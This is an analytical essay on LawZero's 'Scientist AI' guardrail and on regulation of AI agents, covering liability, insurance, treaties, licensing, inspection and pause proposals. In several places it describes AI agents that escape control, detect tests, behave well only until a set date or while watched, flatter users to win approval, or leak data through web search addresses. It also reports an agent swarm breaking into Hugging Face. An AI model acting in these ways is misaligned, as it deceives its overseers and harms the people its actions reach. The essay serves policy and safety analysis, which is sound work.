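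### Selling the guardrail to customers

BGR's *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents* noted in 2025 that the guardrail can only work if AI companies, or organizations that use AI, deploy it. If developers are reluctant, LawZero can turn to the organizations that use AI. A bank could put the guardrail between an agent and the bank's accounts without asking the company that made the agent. Be Giant describes the aim as giving control of AI to the people who use and deploy it.

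A bank would have a better reason to pay for a guardrail than a developer, because the bank would bear the loss if its agent made a costly mistake. Suppose the agent has a 3% chance per year of causing a $100 million loss, and a guardrail lowers that to 1%. The guardrail saves the bank $2 million a year on average, so the bank should be willing to pay up to that amount. Bengio expects early versions to find customers in fields such as banking and the military, where a mistake can be disastrous and buyers may accept a less capable product.

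Customers may also prefer a guardrail from an independent supplier. If the same company makes the agent and the monitor, both may have the same faults. Wiblin thinks a system built very differently would be less likely to side with the agent. Andrew Nathaniel Forde, who heads AI research at KPMG Canada, told Patriquin that the "trust gap" around AI is widening. He said people trust a bridge because an engineer approved the drawings and inspectors check it, and that AI has no equivalent yet.

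The market may be too small to pay for the full system. Patriquin cites a Precedence Research forecast that worldwide sales of AI trust, risk and security products will grow nearly 500%, to $21 billion, by 2035. That is less than a third of what Anthropic alone now earns in a year, and LawZero would have to share the market with suppliers of cheaper monitors.

Sam Ramadori, LawZero's executive director, told Patriquin that if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product, "we'll still be opening champagne bottles". But customers might also not buy it because a cheaper monitor looks just as safe. A bank can count false alarms during a month-long trial, but it can't easily find out whether the monitor would help a deceptive agent in a rare emergency. Sales to banks also wouldn't safeguard the agents that developers use in their own laboratories.

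### Liability and insurance

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that governments could use liability to make investments in safety profitable, even in the short term. Liability makes a developer pay for harm to other people. Suppose the $2 billion design also prevents some smaller accidents, and the developer is fully liable for all of them:

| Event | Total harm | Cut in its probability | Society saves | The liable developer saves |
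|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent destroys customers' data | $1 billion | 20 percentage points | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| An agent causes a regional power cut | $50 billion | 4 percentage points | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Global catastrophe | $100 trillion | 0.1 percentage points | $100 billion | $0.5 billion |

Because the developer is now liable for the smaller accidents, it saves $2.7 billion by adopting the design, and so it adopts it. This liability adds nothing in the last row, because the catastrophe would already cost the developer everything it has.

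However, an ordinary monitor might be cheaper. If one costing $0.3 billion prevented the two smaller accidents equally well, the developer would come out $1.9 billion ahead with the monitor and only $0.7 billion ahead with Scientist AI. This is a serious problem for the liability argument because Scientist AI's main advantage over ordinary monitors is that it should stay honest when a powerful agent tries to escape control, and the damage from an escape could exceed anything a court could make a developer pay.

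Insurance could give developers a reason to guard against the smaller harms. Suppose a company's agents cause average losses of $4 million a year without a guardrail and $1 million with one. An insurer could lower the premium by up to $3 million, which would more than pay for a $2 million guardrail. But the insurer would need evidence that the guardrail works, and nobody has a record of claims for Scientist AI.

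Major insurers have so far balked at covering losses caused by AI, according to Patriquin. That may help LawZero in the short term. A company without insurance bears the whole loss itself, so it has a strong reason to buy a guardrail or keep agents away from dangerous work. Insurance that charged every customer the same premium would weaken that incentive.

### What the state laws require

Three American states have passed laws on the safety of frontier AI. The Paypers summarizes them in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

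| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 |

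None of these laws favours a particular design. A framework sets out how a developer assesses and manages serious risks, and the developer chooses the methods. A developer could comply as easily with an agent trained by reinforcement learning as with Scientist AI.

The penalties are also too small to change the decision. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, but the safety tax in the example is 2,000 times larger. California can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, which could discourage ambitious promises. A developer that promised to check every action with an expensive guardrail and later switched it off would risk a fine that a competitor with no such promise would avoid.

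The laws may help indirectly, though the effects will take years. Incident reports could give insurers some of the information they need to set premiums, and auditors may learn which guardrails work.

### Rules that would change the decision

A government could require developers to prove that a model is safe before they sell it. Bengio wants the proof to have to convince independent scientists, and he thinks governments could demand this more easily once a safe and competitive system exists. Under such a rule, a developer that would make $10 billion in profit from a new model would rather pay a $2 billion safety tax than keep the model off the market.

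Whether the developer then chose Scientist AI would depend on what proof of safety the regulator accepted. If good scores on safety tests were enough, the developer could keep its present method and fix whatever the tests revealed. Since some models detect tests and behave differently in them, a stricter regulator might also ask for evidence about how the developer trained the model. That would favour LawZero's approach, but the regulator would have to inspect the training itself, because a model's answers can't show that its developer followed consequence invariance.

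A rule that applied to every developer would also remove the incentive to leave safety to others. In the example with five developers, each would gain $0.5 billion if the law made all of them adopt the design. A developer could therefore sincerely campaign for a law requiring the design, even if it would not adopt the design on its own. Banning agents or requiring licences for them would go further by restricting the product that competes with Scientist AI.

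Governments could also pay part of the safety tax. A subsidy of just over $1.5 billion would persuade the developer in the first example to adopt a design that saves the world $100 billion on average. Canada and Germany have made a start by giving LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars, as Riehl (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The money pays for research that developers have not chosen to do, but developers would still have to pay to put the results into their products.

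Alternatively, a government could charge developers for using the riskier design. The charge would only have to exceed $1.5 billion, or 1.5% of the expected harm. But to set it fairly, the government would need to know that the safer design cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and nobody can yet measure such a small difference.

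## Why one safe system does not stop others from building agents

A government can charge or subsidize only the developers within its reach, but agents from anywhere can harm its citizens. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the open-source platform Hugging Face, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). Hugging Face had no control over OpenAI's models, however carefully it handled its own.

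Critics can object that the danger comes from the least careful developer able to build a dangerous agent, and that a Scientist AI at another company doesn't change what that developer does. Bengio and colleagues accept the premise, writing in 2025 that less cautious developers are more likely to lose control of their systems and that some people may build a dangerous superintelligence on purpose.

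### Ten developers with a 2% risk each

Imagine ten developers, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next decade. If the risks are independent:

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − 0.02)^10 ≈ 18%

| Change | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| One developer becomes perfectly safe | 17% |
| Five developers become perfectly safe | 10% |
| All ten halve their risk | 10% |

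Halving the risk everywhere does about five times as much good as eliminating it at one company.

Developers don't all carry the same risk. Suppose one reckless developer has an 11% risk and nine careful ones have 1% each, for a combined risk of about 19%. If the reckless developer became perfectly safe, the combined risk would fall to about 9%, but if one of the careful ones did, it would only fall to about 18%. Making one developer safe can therefore matter a great deal, but the developers most willing to adopt a safer design are probably those that were already careful.

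The risks aren't independent either, because frontier developers train their agents in similar ways and the agents may share a flaw. In the extreme case, either all ten agents fail or none do, and the total risk is 2%. Making one developer's agent safe would then leave the total risk at 2%, because the other nine could still fail together.

Developers also react to each other. If the safe developer's customers moved to its competitors, and the extra money and pressure raised each competitor's risk from 2% to just over 2.2%, the benefit would disappear. If the safe developer's success instead led the other nine to cut their risk to 1.5% each, the total risk would fall to 13%. Bengio's case depends on effects like this reduction, and he and his colleagues have suggested several ways a safe system could change what happens elsewhere.

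### Treaties, guardrails and a working example

Bengio and colleagues call global coordination the only solution to the race, and hope that safe access to AI's benefits will help. Suppose agents would earn a country $500 billion a year and Scientist AI would earn it $350 billion. Having Scientist AI would then reduce the country's yearly cost of a ban on agents from $500 billion to $150 billion, and reduce the commercial reward for secretly breaking the ban by the same amount.

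Scientist AI would not remove the military incentive to build agents. A country that kept its agents while its rivals gave theirs up could gain an advantage that no supply of medicines or forecasts would offset. Bengio and colleagues name military supremacy as one of the motives for the race. Scientist AI could reduce what countries lose by signing a treaty to give up agents, but governments would still need a way to detect violations.

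The offer of benefits would appeal most to countries without frontier developers, which would give up little by signing a treaty. In 2023, Bengio suggested to a US advisory committee that a share of the benefits could give countries in the Global South a reason to join. Their signatures would add legitimacy, and some of these countries may later host large data centres, but their joining would not directly restrain the developers that are dangerous now.

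A guardrail requires less of a competitor than a replacement does, because the competitor can keep its agents. If six of the ten equally risky developers used a guardrail that halved their risk, the total would fall from 18% to 13%. In the example with one reckless developer, a guardrail at that company alone would lower the total from 19% to 14%. That is a larger reduction than if the nine careful developers installed it and the reckless one refused, which would leave the total at 15%.

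A possible target, such as a bank, could also protect itself by using a guardrail to check requests from agents whose developers don't use one. This would help against agents that send the bank harmful requests, but not against an agent that gets in through an unknown flaw, because the guardrail would never check that agent's actions.

A working Scientist AI could also deprive developers of an excuse. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September 2026, rejects the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race and calls the race the product of their own choices. If a safer design existed, a regulator or a court could ask why a developer had not used it. American product liability cases often depend on whether a safer design was feasible.

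However, developers' main excuse for continuing to build agents is that their competitors won't stop, and a working example of a safe system doesn't remove that excuse. Developers could also say that a system that only answers questions is a different product from an agent. An agentic Scientist AI that performed as well as their own agents would be much harder to dismiss.

### Defence against unsafe agents

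Defence has the advantage of not needing the reckless developer's cooperation. If defenders could stop half of all dangerous agents before they caused a catastrophe, each developer's 2% risk would in effect become 1%, and the total risk would fall to about 10%.

A non-agentic system could do part of this work, such as helping engineers find flaws in software before an attacker did, or helping doctors choose which vaccines to develop against an engineered virus. This would work best when people had months to prepare.

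But an attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose a power grid's software has 1,000 flaws and the Predictor helps engineers repair 99% of them. Ten remain, and an attacker with a 10% chance of finding each one has a 65% chance of finding at least one. The Predictor's advice is also too slow once an attack has started.

Bengio and colleagues think humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent, because they expect treaties to reduce the danger from rogue systems but not remove it. One threat they describe is a hostile group turning a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent. Such a group could start with a stolen copy of Scientist AI.

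This creates a tension in a programme that began as an alternative to powerful agents. Bengio and colleagues can reply that they object to building such agents before anyone knows how to make them safe, and that Scientist AI would help researchers find out. That reply is consistent, but it makes non-agentic AI a step towards superintelligent agents, at least for defence, and it assumes that the research finishes before an attack comes. If the research showed that no superintelligent agent can be made safe, there would be no safe agent to defend against rogue systems, and protection would depend on preventing those systems from arising.

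Suppose the defender halves the danger from the ten developers but has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe itself. The total risk is then 12%, still well below the 18% without a defender. However, rival powers are unlikely to trust one country's superintelligent agent to protect them. If three powers each built one, and the second and third stopped no additional attacks, the total risk would be 17%. With four, it would be 20%, which is worse than having no defender.

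Rivals might not wait to find out whether the agent was really defensive. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a forum post, argues that the first state or coalition with a decisive AI would threaten the existence of all the others. Because nobody can easily tell when an AI is about to become decisive, the others would have a reason to attack early. A treaty that banned superintelligent agents except for defence would have the same weakness, since any military could call its agent defensive.

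A more limited defensive agent might avoid some of these problems. If it could only disconnect infected computers, and a guardrail checked each action, it would be fast enough to help during an attack and would give its owner little power over others. It probably could not stop a superintelligent attacker, but it could stop weaker agents, which will come first.

### Bengio's coalition of countries

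Bengio told Wiblin in April 2026 that the simplest treaty on advanced AI would have three terms. Countries that develop it would do so safely, using Scientist AI or another method with strong assurances. They would not use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily. And they would share the benefits, because the treaty would not be stable otherwise. He would like the whole world to take part eventually, but a group of countries could start.

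The second term reflects a change in what worries Bengio most. He now thinks a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is more likely than humanity losing control of AI by accident, partly because he sees a technical way to avoid the accident. Such a regime could use AI for surveillance, persuasion and new weapons, and he expects it would be harder to remove than twentieth-century dictatorships.

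Scientist AI would not prevent this and could make it easier, because an honest Predictor would estimate which citizens were likely to rebel as readily as it would forecast rain. The better the treaty's first term works, the more useful AI becomes to whoever controls it, which makes the second term more important.

Bengio's answer is to distribute control over powerful AI so that no single company or government can decide how to use it. This could conflict with safety if every country got its own superintelligent agent, as the four-defender example shows. The coalition could avoid the conflict by building one system and requiring several governments to approve how it is used. In 2023 Bengio favoured a decentralized network of research laboratories, in which a coalition of democracies would prepare countermeasures against rogue AIs. Several laboratories could share defence research without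 each having to run a superintelligent agent.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio co-wrote, proposes a related partnership. Countries outside the United States and China would develop advanced AI together, much as European countries cooperated on the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. The partnership would protect their sovereignty and give them more influence over how the world governs AI.

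In the example with ten developers, this partnership would be an eleventh. Even if it were perfectly safe, the total risk would still be 18%, because the original ten would carry on. If it were as risky as each of the others, the total would rise to 20%. The partnership would therefore do more to reduce the risk of concentrated power than the risk of loss of control, unless its members used their influence to change what the other developers did.

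A coalition of countries would have some leverage over those outside it. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a coalition that included the Netherlands could supply these machines only to countries that accepted the coalition's safety rules. Countries facing that condition might call it economic domination, which the treaty is supposed to rule out.

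### Talks and declarations in late 2026

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so agreements between those two countries would cover the most developers. In September the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help with defence if each country used it to warn the other about an escaped agent.

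Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned that agreement.

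This is more than seemed likely in mid-September, when Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". But neither government has publicly promised to restrict how its companies train agents, and inspectors have no terms to check compliance against if the agreement is unwritten.

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as the first signatories. LawZero also signed. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

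The developers promised to build shutdown mechanisms into their models, even for training and internal use. They also promised to disclose known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". All the signatories committed to common evaluation methods, which would help a regulator compare Scientist AI with an ordinary agent.

The declaration is weak because it mostly leaves the standards to national authorities, so a developer in a country with lax standards can keep its promise without changing much. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the text sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions.

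At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). They could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries also need common ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

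These efforts cover some of Bengio's three terms better than others. The Paris Call and Guterres's framework both deal with the first, safe development. To share the benefits, participants in Barbados proposed regional pools of computer chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power. Nobody has made a general promise not to use AI to dominate others. Guterres came closest when he repeated his call for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but a government could use AI to dominate its neighbours without using such a weapon.

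The UN framework could in principle cover every developer, unlike the Paris Call. But Guterres can only call for it, and the United States and China can each veto a binding Security Council resolution. Bengio told AFP in September that all companies, particularly American ones, must comply with future restrictions. That same month, Trump had several top executives sign an agreement that, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), focuses mainly on self-regulation.

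## Scientist AI as the permitted technology where agents are restricted

None of the declarations of late 2026 specifies which kinds of AI a company may build, but researchers have proposed rules that do. Under these rules, a government would forbid powerful agents or require a licence for them, while companies could still sell systems that only answer questions. Scientist AI would then no longer have to beat agents in the market, which it would probably struggle to do.

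### Where to draw the line

In 2023, Bengio suggested banning "executives" and "experimentalists", AI systems that act in the world, unless their developers proved them safe. He didn't say who would judge the proof. The ban would not cover "pure scientists", which study what others have observed. Bengio called for national and international rules and named the agreements on nuclear power and human cloning as examples to learn from.

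A year later he co-wrote a stricter proposal, *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). It focuses on long-term planning agents, which choose actions by how well they serve a goal over a long period. Such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and tests of a sufficiently capable one probably won't reveal this. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not let developers build such agents and should tightly control the resources needed to build them. They would enforce the ban through mandatory reporting and production controls.

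The 2023 post did not specify what would count as proof of safety. Under the 2024 proposal, passing tests would not count. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) gives a simple example of how tests can fail, in which an agent behaves harmlessly until a set date, by which time its developer has released it. The paper proposes regulating agents according to how autonomously they operate.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has a more detailed plan. In the institute's *Why we should build AI tools not AI replacements*, he says he wants purpose-built tools under meaningful human control. He thinks the most dangerous systems are those that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so it would not face the strictest rules under his plan.

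Aguirre's 2025 plan would cap the computation behind any AI system at 10^27 elementary calculations in total and 10^20 per second while it runs. Developers of systems below the caps would need licences, with stricter requirements for more capable systems. A developer whose system combined all three properties would also face strict liability, which means paying for harm even after taking reasonable care. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that their systems are weak, narrow or "passive".

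| Proposal | Forbidden | Allowed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, 2023 | Powerful AI that acts in the world, unless proven safe | AI that proposes theories | National and international regulators, not specified further |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2024 | Sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, even if they pass tests | Less capable agents and systems that don't plan | Governments, using developers' reports |
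| Aguirre, 2025 | Any AI above the computing caps | Licensed systems below the caps, with lighter rules for passive, narrow or weak ones | Countries that host the AI, a regulator and the courts |

Aguirre's caps would also limit Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues expect their system to become safer and more accurate as it gets more computing power, so a cap meant to restrain agents could stop LawZero from making its Predictor more reliable. The caps would also need regular tightening. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for the same image recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, five years from now 10^27 calculations would achieve what takes about 10^29 today.

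A public statement has the same effect. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that over 50,000 people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The statement makes no exception for a superintelligence that only answers questions.

### What an inspector would check

An inspector can't tell from a system's answers how its developer trained it, so they would have to examine the training itself, as well as how customers use the system.

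The inspector would first check the training objective, reading the code to confirm that the model's score depends only on how well it accounts for a fixed dataset. Since a developer could show one program and run another, the inspector could also rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of training from saved copies of the model and compare the results. Aguirre describes a way to automate some of this, using chips that produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and computing power behind a training run.

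To find out whether deployment outcomes feed back into training, the inspector would need the company's records of why it released each version. A developer might train five versions a month, all with the approved objective, and keep the one that sells best. Each choice passes at most 2.3 bits of information about customers' reactions into the product, or 28 bits a year. Reinforcement learning on millions of user ratings can pass on far more, but even this much selection favours versions that influence people. A complete ban on choosing versions by their deployment outcomes would prevent a developer from going back to the old version after a new one had hurt people. It would be better to allow withdrawals for safety reasons and make developers report them.

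A system that starts every query afresh can't carry a plan from one query to the next, so Bengio and colleagues want to rule out persistent memory both inside the model and outside it. An inspector could test for memory by asking the same question before and after 1,000 unrelated ones and seeing whether the probability changed. A doctor could still have the system consider a patient's history by including it in each question.

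To check access to tools, the inspector would list everything the system can trigger, including actions that seem harmless. A web search, for example, can send information out, because the address of a requested page can contain a message.

The scaffold would probably take the most work to inspect. The inspector would have to check whether an answer can lead to an action, or to another query, without a person deciding that it should. Having a person click "approve" may not be enough. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful human approval. An employee who approves 480 suggestions in an eight-hour day has one minute for each. The inspector could slip in 20 obviously bad suggestions and count how many the employee approves.

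### Three systems under inspection

A hospital might use the Predictor to advise a doctor on which patients need a scan. A logistics company might put the same Predictor in an automatic loop that reorders stock, reads the results and decides what to order next. Another company might sell an ordinary chatbot that it trained on users' approval.

| Check | Predictor with a human reader | Predictor in an automatic loop | Chatbot trained on approval |
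|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Account for a fixed dataset | The same | Imitate text, then win approval |
| Deployment outcomes in training | No | No | Yes, through user ratings |
| Memory between queries | None | The scaffold keeps a record | Often, in saved conversations |
| Tools | None | Places orders | None in the simplest version |
| Scaffold | Shows the answer to a doctor | Acts and asks again | Shows the reply to a user |
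| Result | Permit | Treat as an agent | Depends on the rule |

The first system passes every check. The other two show why a regulator has to check both training and use. A rule about training alone would permit the second system, which has the same model as the first but acts in the world all day. The simplest chatbot would pass a rule about use alone, even though its training taught it to please people and perhaps to mislead them.

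A regulator could treat the stock-ordering system as an agent without banning it. Bengio and colleagues list several ways to make an agent less dangerous, such as narrowing its knowledge, limiting its actions and how far ahead it can plan, and adding a guardrail. The regulator could turn these into licence conditions. The company might get a licence for a system that can order only from listed suppliers, spend up to $10,000 a day and plan one week ahead.

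How close the chatbot comes to being an agent depends largely on how long the developer waits before measuring approval. If users rate each reply as they read it, training rewards flattery but does little to reward planning. If the developer instead rewards the model when a customer renews a subscription six months later, training favours whatever keeps people subscribed, including making them dependent on the chatbot. Even without tools, this second version is closer to the long-term planning agents that Cohen and colleagues want to ban. A regulator could permit the first version under ordinary consumer law while refusing to certify it as non-agentic.

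### From Predictor to agent in a few lines of code

The stock-ordering company needed only a scaffold that acts on each answer and feeds the result into the next question to turn a Predictor into an agent. Bengio acknowledged this possibility in 2023, when he called the question-answering part of his design the "AI Agent" because its answers can direct actions. The scaffold doesn't change the model, so a Predictor that passed inspection could be running as an agent the next day.

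This is the most serious weakness of a rule that permits Predictors. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. The rule has to cover not just the training but also how people use the model and who can copy its weights, the numbers that training produces and that the model needs to run.

The most effective remedy is to keep the weights in a few guarded data centres and let customers send in their questions. If 1,000 organizations each held a copy, and each had a 0.1% chance per year of having it stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a given year would be 63%. With five data centres, it would be about 5%, even if each were ten times as likely to lose its copy, perhaps because thieves focused on them. Central hosting also lets a government revoke a customer's access, which it can't do to someone who has stolen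 a copy.

The drawback is that nobody could release the model openly. Hospitals would have to send patients' data to someone else's computers, and poorer countries would depend on whoever ran the data centres. Those operators would also gain considerable power, the danger that now worries Bengio most.

Operators could also limit the number of questions each account can ask. A person who reads every answer might ask 200 a day. An agent loop that takes 300 steps, considers 50 actions at each step, and asks whether each action would succeed and whether it would cause harm needs 30,000 answers. A limit of 1,000 questions a day per account would stop the loop, unless its owner spread the questions over 30 accounts. The limit would also stop a chemist who wants to screen a million compounds and is not building an agent. The operator could make exceptions after looking at what customers ask, but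 customers would lose some of their privacy.

A stricter remedy would let the model run only with scaffolds that a regulator had approved. Aguirre thinks chips could enforce such limits. A chip might connect only to other chips on an approved list, or stop working when its licence expired. He says current AI chips have the hardware for a first version. But companies change their software every day, and waiting even a week for each approval would be expensive. Whoever controlled the licences could also disable the chips used by a competitor or a foreign hospital.

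Developers could instead sell narrower models. A chemistry model that knows little about computers or people would make a poor general agent, even when run in a loop. It would also miss connections between fields, such as when a method from physics solves a problem in medicine.

A Scientist AI could also lead to an agent without being run in a loop. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that if someone asked how to cure cancer, the system might list steps that include building an agent to do it. In LawZero's design, a person or another component would have to suggest building the agent before the Predictor could rate the idea. Anyone who knowingly followed that advice would break the ban. The harder case is a plan so technical that its reader doesn't notice the software it describes is an agent. The guardrail would have to recognise that the plan describes an agent, and the definition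 of harm would have to include building one.

### What the system would be for during a pause

A pause on all advanced AI would delay new medicines as well as the dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalled that his father died of a disease that researchers cured just a few years later. Aguirre accepts that cures would come later without autonomous general AI and calls this "a real cost", but he thinks people could get almost everything they want from AI tools.

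An invented example shows how much Scientist AI would help. A disease kills 500,000 people a year, and researchers would cure it in six years with agents, eight years with Predictors and 15 years with neither. Compared with no pause, a pause on all advanced AI would lead to 4.5 million more deaths, and a pause that spared Predictors would lead to one million more. If the only aim were to save people alive today, a pause that spared Predictors would have to lower the chance of human extinction by more than one in 8,000 to be worthwhile, and a total pause by more than one in 1,800. With 100 such diseases, the thresholds would be one in 80 and one in 18, so a pause that spared Predictors would be much easier to justify than a total pause.

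Governments would also need help assessing risk when deciding which agents to license and when to end the pause. A developer profits if its agent is licensed, so regulators could not put much trust in its own risk estimate. An honest Predictor could provide an estimate without that conflict of interest, although its data would contain no agents as powerful as the ones it had to assess. Scientists would have to treat its estimate as evidence to debate. A government that ended the pause simply because the estimate was low would be letting an AI make the decision.

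The third use is safety research. Amodei says a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently as agents and researchers could learn little from them about the dangers. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. A pause that removed every agent would therefore deprive safety researchers of what they need to study. Researchers could instead keep existing agents in sealed laboratories and use the Predictor to help interpret the records.

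If a pause began now, no finished Scientist AI would exist for governments to permit. They would have to permit existing chatbots without tools instead, and these fail the check on training. The first rules would therefore have to restrict how people use AI, and governments could add a requirement about training once a Predictor existed.

### The slowdown plans of 2026

The July open letter "Pacing the Frontier" doesn't distinguish agents from non-agents. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not call for a slowdown yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the aim as tools for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, prints the full text and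 counts 1,224 signatories from frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter.

The signatories worry about AI that does AI research, because progress could then outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. A rule based on that worry would not cover an agent that handles refunds, but it could cover a Predictor that chooses experiments for training the next model, especially if a coding agent ran them. Bengio's rule would do nearly the opposite, covering the refund agent and leaving out the Predictor.

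State lawmakers use similarly general terms. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws urge developers to coordinate the pace of frontier AI development until work on alignment and safety catches up.

Amodei's plans come closer to Bengio's concerns but don't make the distinction either. In September, one of his two reasons for slowing down was the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier.

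The speed limit is a waiting period before a developer may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days. The company's wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). During the wait, Anthropic could still sell the model as an agent for any other purpose. The rule would give Scientist AI no commercial advantage, because a customer could buy either product on the first day.

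The embedded evaluators would be more useful to Bengio. They would have the kind of access employees have and assess training methods as well as finished models, much as supervisors sometimes work inside banks. They could read the training code and ask why a company chose one version over another. If Congress adopted this part of Amodei's plan, it could later add a rule about agents without creating a new inspectorate.

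The plan's reliance on testing is harder to reconcile with the argument of Cohen and colleagues. A law that let developers release any agent that passed its tests would also allow agents that behave well only while someone is watching. Evaluators who can see the training reduce that problem, but they would need authority to reject an agent because of how its developer trained it.

### Objections to the plans

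David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, opposes a system of government approval and wants product liability to discipline developers instead. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wish and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also told CBS News that the fear of AI "is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

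Liability could favour Scientist AI if lawmakers followed Aguirre's suggestion of strict liability for powerful general agents and milder rules for passive systems. A developer could then lower its legal costs by choosing the safer design, though liability would still do little about the worst catastrophes. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability. He says companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Under that standard, victims would have to show what the developer did wrong, which is difficult when nobody fully understands how the agent works.

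Sacks has a better case against computing thresholds. In October he criticised a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for treating every model above 10^25 calculations as a frontier system. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his warning that the bill would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. A threshold like this would also treat a start-up's Predictor and its agent alike. An exemption for non-agentic systems would fix that, but the start-up would have to be inspected to qualify, and it might find this as burdensome as the original rule.

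Others object to who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow. Bengio has a milder conflict of interest. LawZero is a nonprofit, but a ban on agents would create demand for its Scientist AI. That is a good reason to let an independent body write the inspection criteria and to certify any design that meets them.

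Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants developers to stop, not just slow down. He compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, whom Mowshowitz quotes, doubts that security measures or oversight could restrain a self-improving superintelligence. If Soares is right, licensing powerful agents would be a mistake even with good inspectors, and the outright ban that Cohen and colleagues propose would be safer.

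Opponents of pauses reply that defenders learn by working with real systems. Improve the News Foundation's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* includes a statement that pausing research makes AI more dangerous for this reason, and that regulating what nobody has built is "backwards". Research on existing agents in sealed laboratories would partly answer the first objection, though defenders would see fewer of the surprises that occur in ordinary use. The objection to regulating what nobody has built is weaker after July, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had already been built.

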